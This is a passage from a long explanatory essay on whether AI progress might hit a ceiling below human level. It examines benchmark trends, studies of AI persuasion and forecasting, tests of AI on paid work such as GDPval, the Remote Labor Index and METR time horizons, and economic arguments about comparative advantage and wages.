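| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | not measured | under 10%, January 2025 | 48.4%, February 2026 |
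| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | not measured | 125.8, March 2023 | 167, September 2026 |

None of these records has flattened below a known human level. Only the two ARC tests have a human level to compare with, and AI has passed the average person on one of them. On the other, ARC-AGI-3, AI was still below the human level in September, but its best score had doubled since July.

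Changes to the tests make some of the gains hard to measure. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% and 97.6% are therefore for different sets of problems. OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra got the higher score, had commissioned the test and had access to many of the original problems. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in a neutral set-up, 37 points lower than with software suited to it, so a plateau may be caused by the software around a model.

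Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started low by design, because its makers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Errors in the answer key may also keep scores well below 100%, however capable the model. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. If a fifth of a test's official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score about 80%.

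The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems. It uses models' results on many tests to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so Epoch can add harder tests without starting a new scale. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026. But the index has no maximum and no human score, so it can't show how far AI is from the human level. It also covers only abilities for which somebody has built a test.

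### Full marks and paid work

When AI scores near the maximum on a benchmark, the result disproves any claim that machines can't do that kind of problem. The result doesn't show that machines can do a job, because most benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems with answers that are easy to mark. An accountant, by contrast, has to find out which problem her client has before she can solve it.

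In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare benchmarks to "false summits", peaks that climbers mistake for the top until they reach them and see a higher one behind. For decades researchers assumed that a machine that could pass for a human in conversation could also do many complex jobs. Language models can now arguably pass, but they only weakly meet that expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor think new tests, which critics see as sceptics changing the standard whenever AI meets it, are to be expected because a good test is so hard to design in advance.

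A model can score higher than its predecessor and still be less useful. In December 2026 the blogger Zvi judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. That is one user's opinion, and tests built from real jobs are better evidence.

### When the task is the limit

AI might also stop improving because nobody could do any better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and no available information could improve that estimate. Forecasts are often graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Forecasting 70% gives an average score of 0.21, which no person or machine can beat, while forecasting 60% gives 0.22. If both people and AI stay near 0.21, they have reached a task limit.

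Narayanan and Kapoor think many kinds of work are like this. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they expect it to leave people far behind on few real-world mental tasks, as it did in chess. In many others, they argue, much of the error is "irreducible" and people are already near the limit. For example, they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

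Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion don't imply a silicon ceiling, because both allow AI to equal people. They are still useful because they were published before the main results came in. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both as already falsified or soon to be. Judging that claim requires attention to the predictions' wording, especially the condition that the persuasion be against people's own self-interest.

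### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In most conversations, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

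The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight hours of practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, 43 of the debaters came back and were still 4.1 points behind it. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

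The AI's advantage in persuasion came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Groups that made more claims were also more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

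In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with AI or with a professional from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and the professionals increased it by about 7 pence.

These results don't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing an opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice, and giving up part of £1 for a good cause is barely acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier test, in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, so they aren't changing the prediction after the fact.

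The results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. If they were, AI could not have beaten world-class debaters so clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, but it mattered a great deal in typed argument. AI's advantage may be smaller elsewhere, since the study didn't test persuasion in person or between people who know each other. The advantage had also shrunk when Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's from 7.3 to a level too small to detect.

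### Forecasting

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI forecasters (bots) and a team of its best human forecasters (Pros). A score of zero means the two sides are equal. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the next three. Someone looking at those results in mid-2025 might well have concluded that AI had stopped improving well below the human level. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the bots at −1.25 for early 2026. With ten Pros and 99 questions, that gap is too small to show that the Pros were better, and a modest difference in either direction is possible. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would pass the Pros by the middle of 2027.

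Other results support the same conclusion. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems took first, second and fifth place against hundreds of entrants in a Metaculus tournament that ended in September.

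Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but its objections are specific. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated their performance since. The superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that almost exactly matched the betting-market prices it had been shown.

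Copying is a serious problem for this test, because a market price already contains the judgement of many people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters, human and AI, that ForecastBench had tested by August had demonstrably beaten the prices it was given. A system could therefore get close to the superforecasters' score on those questions with very little judgement of its own.

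So far the prediction about forecasting has held. AI has caught up with trained people on many questions, but nobody has shown that it meaningfully outperforms a good human team on geopolitics. It may still be behind on some kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November, reports that specialists thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash.

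Daniel Reeves thinks that if AI now levels off at forecasting, the task itself would be the reason. He co-wrote a study which found that prediction markets predicted American football, baseball and cinema takings only slightly better than simple statistics did. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather, and expects AI to become only slightly better than people at it. He also thinks a plateau in forecasting would be little evidence about other work, because he expects AI to become far better than people at most things.

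The blogger Scott Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will get far ahead of human forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he points out that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable, for example with salary caps. Expert forecasters on Metaculus improve on blind guessing by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for sports markets. He still roughly estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to something that was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it only 54% to 62%.

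If AI forecasts became more accurate than human ones, that would show that people had not reached the limit of the task. A plateau at the human level would be harder to interpret. Greater accuracy might be impossible, or AI might have learned so much from human forecasts and market prices that it has the same systematic errors.

### Past predictions

People on both sides of the argument cite each other's failed predictions. Sceptics have often said that some ability was beyond computers shortly before a computer showed it, as Dreyfus did with amateur chess. In 2025, a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that was probably true then, but that the models are now close. He had also doubted that language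 models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind after they solved important open problems in mathematics.

Optimists have made many wrong predictions too. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, hoped to make significant progress with ten people in two months. Driverless taxis arrived years later than predicted. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. The hiring shows he was wrong about jobs, but it doesn't show how well AI reads scans, because radiologists do many other things and hospitals may be ordering more scans.

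Such lists prove less than they seem to, because people choose the examples after they know the results. Suppose sceptics had named 100 things AI would never do, and AI had since done 40 of them. A list of the 40 would look damning, but any tasks that a silicon ceiling rules out would be among the other 60. A claim that AI will never do something can be proved wrong but not right, so the list of sceptics' mistakes can only get longer. Promises with a date have the opposite problem, because a promise that isn't met by its date has failed even if AI does the work five years later.

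The sceptics' mistakes are still a good reason to distrust anyone's intuition that a task is beyond machines. It is also reasonable to expect a long delay between an impressive demonstration and dependable work, given the optimists' mistakes.

Forecasts recorded in advance and scored later are better evidence than either list. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about the future of AI and other risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But both had badly underestimated AI in mathematics. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google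 DeepMind did so in July 2025. However, an olympiad is a contest with clear answers, and the forecasters might have done better on a question about hospital work.

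## How AI systems do on paid tasks

Some researchers have tested AI on work that people do for a living and had people judge the results. The two broadest tests seem to contradict each other. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on one test and 6% on the other.

### Office work with a clear brief

GPT-5.5 got the higher score on GDPval, which OpenAI built. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they chose the tasks:

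1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output.
2. In each sector they picked the occupations that earn the most in total and are "predominantly digital", meaning that people do at least 60% of the work on a computer. An OpenAI model sorted the tasks in a US government database into digital and non-digital. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.
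3. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations.
4. Each professional turned pieces of real work into tasks. A task consists of a request, any files needed to carry it out, and the professional's own finished version.

The list includes registered nurses, but GDPval covers only nursing work that ends in a document, such as a care plan.

There are 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Human graders scored AI on 220 of them, five per occupation. A grader from the task's occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. Each comparison usually took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the grader thought the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's.

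The best model when OpenAI launched the test was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was rated as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Anthropic makes Claude, so OpenAI evidently hadn't tilted the test towards its own models. The score was still below human level, because ties count as successes and two equally good professionals would each score more than 50% against the other.

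Some early failures were trivial. More than half of the PDFs that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced had stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general instruction telling the model to check its work, which removed the squares and raised its score by about five percentage points. Across all the models, the most common reason for losing was failing to follow the request fully.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. A more serious weakness is that each request contains everything the worker needs to know. Performance fell when Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context.

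Scores rose quickly after launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI reported these figures itself. An average of about 85% could mean that the model loses occasionally on every task, or that it nearly always loses on 15% of them. Only the second pattern would suggest that some tasks are beyond its ability.

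Later results compare models with one another, so they don't measure how far the models are from a professional. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis adapted the tasks into GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings like those in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, so it should win about four comparisons out of five. But in September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points behind Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

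### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built the second test. The test, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contains 240 projects, collected mostly by paying freelancers for samples of past work. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

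An AI agent, a model that can operate software by itself over many steps, gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree almost as often, about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex. Evaluators spent only about 11 minutes on each project, so they may have missed some hidden faults.

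The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were worth less on average than the full set. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI work they examined, missing parts in 36%, corrupted files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another case, a house looked different from one picture to the next.

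By July 2026 the best rate was about six times higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 that month. According to The Decoder, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

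Better models account for only part of this rise. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which is three-quarters of what the median freelancer charged. It also gave the newer agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved it or the money ran out. Nobody has published results for the old models with the new set-up, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the models.

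### Why the two tests disagree

The obvious explanation is that Remote Labor Index projects are larger. The average project took a person 29 hours, about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and a client may reject a whole project because of one bad part. By LeCun's arithmetic for compounding errors, a system that does each part acceptably 85% of the time would get a whole 12-part project right only about 14% of the time.

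This explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that AI should do worse on longer projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they failed at some things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game as it runs.

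The kind of work therefore seems to matter more than its length. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, video, architecture and 3D modelling, and AI systems' early successes on it were mainly in audio editing, simple images, reports and data collection. A legal brief is mostly text, which models handle well, while architectural drawings have to match the building and one another.

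The clarity of the instructions explains less, because Mazeika and colleagues also made sure that each brief and its files held enough information to finish the job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

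People are not known to score 100% on either test. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse work than the first, and evaluators would mark that work as a failure. An AI system could therefore reach human level on the Remote Labor Index well before it passed every project.

### How METR estimates time horizons

METR uses the length of a task to measure its difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which works roughly like this:

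1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred computer tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR records how long each task takes those who succeed, or estimates the time if it has no reliable attempts.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program checks whether it has succeeded.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person.
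4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve can be written as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᴮ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is 1/2), and *B* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

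METR's estimates have risen steeply:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

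The first four figures come from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated its estimates for recent models by up to about a fifth, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat high.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years takes about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

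A model's measured time horizon depends on the tasks used. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and more than an hour longer on the second. Its failures were also concentrated in particular tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

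### Half the time and four times in five

An employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is much shorter. Before the March correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%, only about a fourteenth as long. GPT-4's 80% horizon was 37 seconds, about a sixth of its 50% horizon.

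On the fitted curve, Opus 4.6 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about nine seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would need many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could change the result a lot. The nine-second figure is therefore a rough extrapolation, but it shows that a hospital can learn little from a long 50% horizon about whether it can leave a system unsupervised. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to keep growing at a similar rate.

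METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Once the agent succeeds at nearly all the tasks, small changes in the results can move the estimate by many hours. Because of this problem, called benchmark saturation, nobody knows how far above 16 hours Claude Mythos Preview is. In June METR also published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but described them as not robust.

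METR's measure covers a narrow range of work. A follow-up, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), looked at other fields, including self-driving cars and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The flat success rates on the Remote Labor Index suggest that for some work a time horizon isn't a meaningful summary.

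### Using ordinary software

Much office work involves moving information between programs designed for people. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on complete tasks in real desktop software, using the screen as a person would. The benchmark has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents lose track of requirements, mishandle information they found earlier, overlook things the screen doesn't show and fail to check their results.

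Scores are much lower on longer workflows. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on an earlier version of OSWorld with shorter tasks, but only 47.5% on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol on the workflows that need no internet connection. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. OpenAI reported all these results itself.

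The September scores include credit for unfinished work. An agent that completed eight of the ten parts of every workflow could score 80% without finishing any of them. Astra's score of 72.6% therefore doesn't mean it could do that share of the jobs.

Independent tests can give quite different results from a company's own. AutomationBench tests business workflows such as moving customer records between programs. OpenAI reports a score of 41.4% for Astra, more than twice the 18.1% for the older Sol. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test and got 69% for Astra and 60% for Sol, which is a smaller improvement and leaves less room for further progress.

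### Research as a paid job

AI research is a useful test because it combines programming, which models do well, with deciding what to try and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors graded their work.

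The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The original authors rejected both results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and another run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach. But they also know the subject well enough to notice when a polished report has little substance, which hurried reviewers might miss. The result is better evidence of what those models couldn't do in 2026 than of what later models will be able to do.

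OpenAI's figures about its own research look more favourable. The company built tests from real tasks such as finding faults in research software, speeding up code for chips and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% overall, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. On fault-finding, the score rose from 50% to 68.3%. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, was within two points of it overall and beat it on two of the tests, so small differences between models may be mostly noise.

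The writer Ramez Naam, who asked in September 2026 where the predicted "intelligence explosion" was, interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He and the 16-point rise can both be right if improvement on exercises with a clear score hasn't carried over to messier work. The same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Paid interns also need help, so the system can fall short of replacing a researcher without having failed as an intern.

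### Where systems still fail most

The same kinds of failure come up in several of these tests, and most of them have become less common in newer models:

| Kind of work | What goes wrong | Has the gap narrowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Design, animation and 3D models | The work looks amateurish, or its parts don't match | Yes, but most of it is still below professional quality |
| Transcribing music, trying out games | Agents fail at things a skilled person does quickly | Nobody has published a trend for these projects |
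| Long jobs in desktop software | Agents lose track of requirements and don't check results | Yes, by 15 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's figures |
| Reasoning over professional documents | An answer misses at least one required point | Slightly: from 27% fully correct for Sol to 31% for Astra |
| Checking their own work | Agents treat poor work as finished | Partly, with help from a second agent |
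| Requests with missing context | The result doesn't fit what the client needed | OpenAI says so for Astra, but gives no comparison with people |
| Open-ended research | Agents do the engineering but don't answer the question | Too few cases to tell |

In design, the gap between AI and people can narrow on a test and remain in paid work. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI's models rose from 55.8% with GPT-5.5 to 95.9% with Astra in about five months. But when the Center for AI Safety examined Fable 5's engagement ring, it found the prongs that hold the stone too crude for professional work. These results come from different models, and nobody has published a Remote Labor Index score for Astra. Even so, a ring also has to look good and survive being worn, which is harder to score than matching a given shape.

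OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 at turning printed string quartets into digital notation, while Sol scored 0.19. This is a large gain in reading music, but a freelancer who transcribes a recording also has to hear which notes each instrument is playing.

Poor self-checking is especially harmful because it hides other faults. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure, even though it had matched them overall on earlier models. To catch the fake picture, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which is the sort of work the agents do badly.

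The documents row shows the least improvement, but a four-point rise from one model to the next is weak evidence for or against a silicon ceiling. A ceiling would cause some failures to persist without getting smaller through several generations of models and improvements in the software around them, and none of these failures has done so yet.

### What the tests leave out

The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people. These exclusions make the tests fairer and easier to repeat, but they also remove part of how freelancers earn a living. A freelancer may learn only from a phone call that the client has asked for the wrong thing, and she may need to keep a client after a late delivery or a disagreement about money.

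These tests also don't measure how well AI would do in a long-term job. METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do a day's work of an experienced employee, who already knows why the accounts have two versions and whom to ask about them. Even the six-day research runs were too short to show whether an agent would be more useful in its second year than in its first week. Such improvement depends on continual learning, which current models mostly lack.

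All these tests leave out physical work. The Remote Labor Index excludes even local photography. GDPval can count an occupation as digital even when up to 40% of its work is done away from a computer, so a model could write better care plans than every nurse in the sample without being able to turn a patient in bed. Physical work has to be tested with robots, which are much further from human level.

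Responsibility is even harder to test, because each of these tests ends when somebody marks the work. A nurse who writes a care plan has to notice when it isn't working, change it and explain to the family what went wrong. She can also lose her licence. A win rate also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do. An untidy slide and a dangerous dose each count as one loss, although a hospital could overlook the slide and might never use the system again after the dangerous dose.

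## Reasons people might keep work that machines can do

Even a machine that passed every test of a nurse's work, at the bedside as well as on paper, might not replace nurses. The hospital could have better uses for its machines, patients could ask for a person, or the law could require one. So if people still have jobs in fifty years, that won't prove there is a silicon ceiling. A ceiling on only a few tasks could still hold back growth if the rest of the economy depends on those tasks, and the people who do them could be very well paid.

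### Comparative advantage

A worker has a comparative advantage at a task if she gives up less other work to do it than a rival would. She can have this advantage even if the rival is better at everything. Imagine a company that sells summaries of medical records for $1 each and has to answer 40 phone calls a day. It has one machine, which works eight hours a day, and it is considering hiring a person.

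| | Summaries per hour | Calls per hour | Summaries given up per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Working alone, the machine spends two hours a day on the 40 calls and six hours writing 600 summaries. If the person takes all the calls, which fills her eight-hour day, the machine can write 800 summaries. The extra 200 summaries add $200 a day to the company's sales, so the company could pay her up to $25 an hour, even though the machine is four times as fast on the phone and 20 times as fast at summaries.

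This result depends on machines being scarce. Suppose the company can now rent as many as it likes for $4 an hour. An hour of the person's calls saves 15 minutes of machine time, which costs $1, so the company won't pay her more than $1 an hour. Under any ordinary minimum wage, it wouldn't hire her at all. Her comparative advantage hasn't changed, since she still gives up one summary per call and the machine still gives up five.

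The forum essay *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer of them than before the car. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. According to *What about the horses*, a reply to this objection, some critics accept that human labour would keep some value but doubt that it would be worth enough to live on.

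### Restrepo's world of plentiful computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to pay in the long run if computers could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing without limit. He therefore assumes that there is no silicon ceiling. Each kind of work has a value α, the amount of computing that replaces one unit of human work. No computer could do a task with an infinite α, but he assumes that every α eventually becomes finite.

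He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of this work also grows or its value rises without limit. Possible examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. It might include hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists.

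Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might seem to reserve some kinds for people. Suppose that only people grew food while machines did everything else. The output of everything else would keep growing while the supply of food stood still, and at some point an extra unit of computing would be worth more in farming than elsewhere. People could go on farming, but they would work alongside machines doing the same job.

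A worker's pay then settles at the value of the computing that would replace her:

*wage* = *A* × *CEU*

*A* is the value of what one more unit of computing produces. *CEU* (compute-equivalent units) is the computing needed to replace a worker at the most demanding task she can do. In the phone call example, it is 15 minutes of machine time for each hour she works. If matching a brain takes only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chip rental price given earlier would cap pay for desk work at about $2.50 an hour once the right software existed.

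People may keep some supplementary work entirely because computing is more useful elsewhere. But they earn even less than the formula gives, since at any higher wage it would be worth using computers instead. An observer might conclude that machines can't do these jobs, when they can but it isn't worth using the computing that way.

As computing grows, wages stay the same and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If all human work is worth ten units of computing and the economy has another 100 units, people earn about 9% of total income. When the economy has 10,000 units, they earn the same pay, but it is only 0.1% of the total. This part of the argument depends on computing continuing to grow. If a shortage of chips or energy stopped that growth early, people would keep a larger share, though the cost of replacing them would still limit their pay.

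Restrepo doesn't expect workers as a group to end up poorer than they were before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. He acknowledges that this reasoning fails if production needs something else in limited supply, such as land, because the workers in the zone would have to outbid the machines' owners for it. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett (2025) is more worried. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to stay alive if investment can't quickly expand the supply of such resources.

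Restrepo's distinction also helps show when a silicon ceiling would matter. If computers could never match people at one bottleneck task, the economy could keep growing only if the value of that work rose without limit, and the people doing it could become very rich. A permanent ceiling on portrait painting, by contrast, would affect few people besides painters and their customers.

High pay for a human skill isn't evidence of a silicon ceiling. Restrepo describes a transition in which computing is plentiful but programs that can do people's work arrive one at a time. Workers whose skills no program can yet replace may earn a large premium, but only until someone writes a program for their last remaining task.

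### Work that customers want a person to do

Chess programs have been far better than any human for years, yet the players in the 2024 world championship match competed for a prize fund of $2.5 million. Spectators want to see what a person can do under pressure, so even a perfect game between two machines isn't a substitute.

A silicon ceiling is a limit on performance, so a preference for human workers doesn't count as one, even if it lasts for ever. For example, if the job is described as "playing chess as a human being", then by definition no computer will ever do it, however well computers play.

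Care may be a more important case, because it employs so many people. A machine might recognise that a dying patient is frightened and say exactly the right thing, but the patient might still want somebody who feels something for him, and a machine without experiences couldn't. However, many jobs involve sympathy only because a person has always done them, and customers may not miss it, as most people who file their tax returns online don't seem to.

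Restrepo thinks that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. Many people probably wouldn't, but some would, and nobody has tested his assumption that more computing can always overcome that preference.

People usually give up a preference for human workers if keeping it means accepting much worse work. A patient may choose a human doctor over an equally good machine, but far fewer would do so if the doctor missed one cancer in 50 and the machine missed one in 1,000. Tastes may also change as children grow up with machines that care for them well. A preference for people protects jobs only while customers can tell whether a person or a machine did the work.

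### Work reserved to people by law or morality

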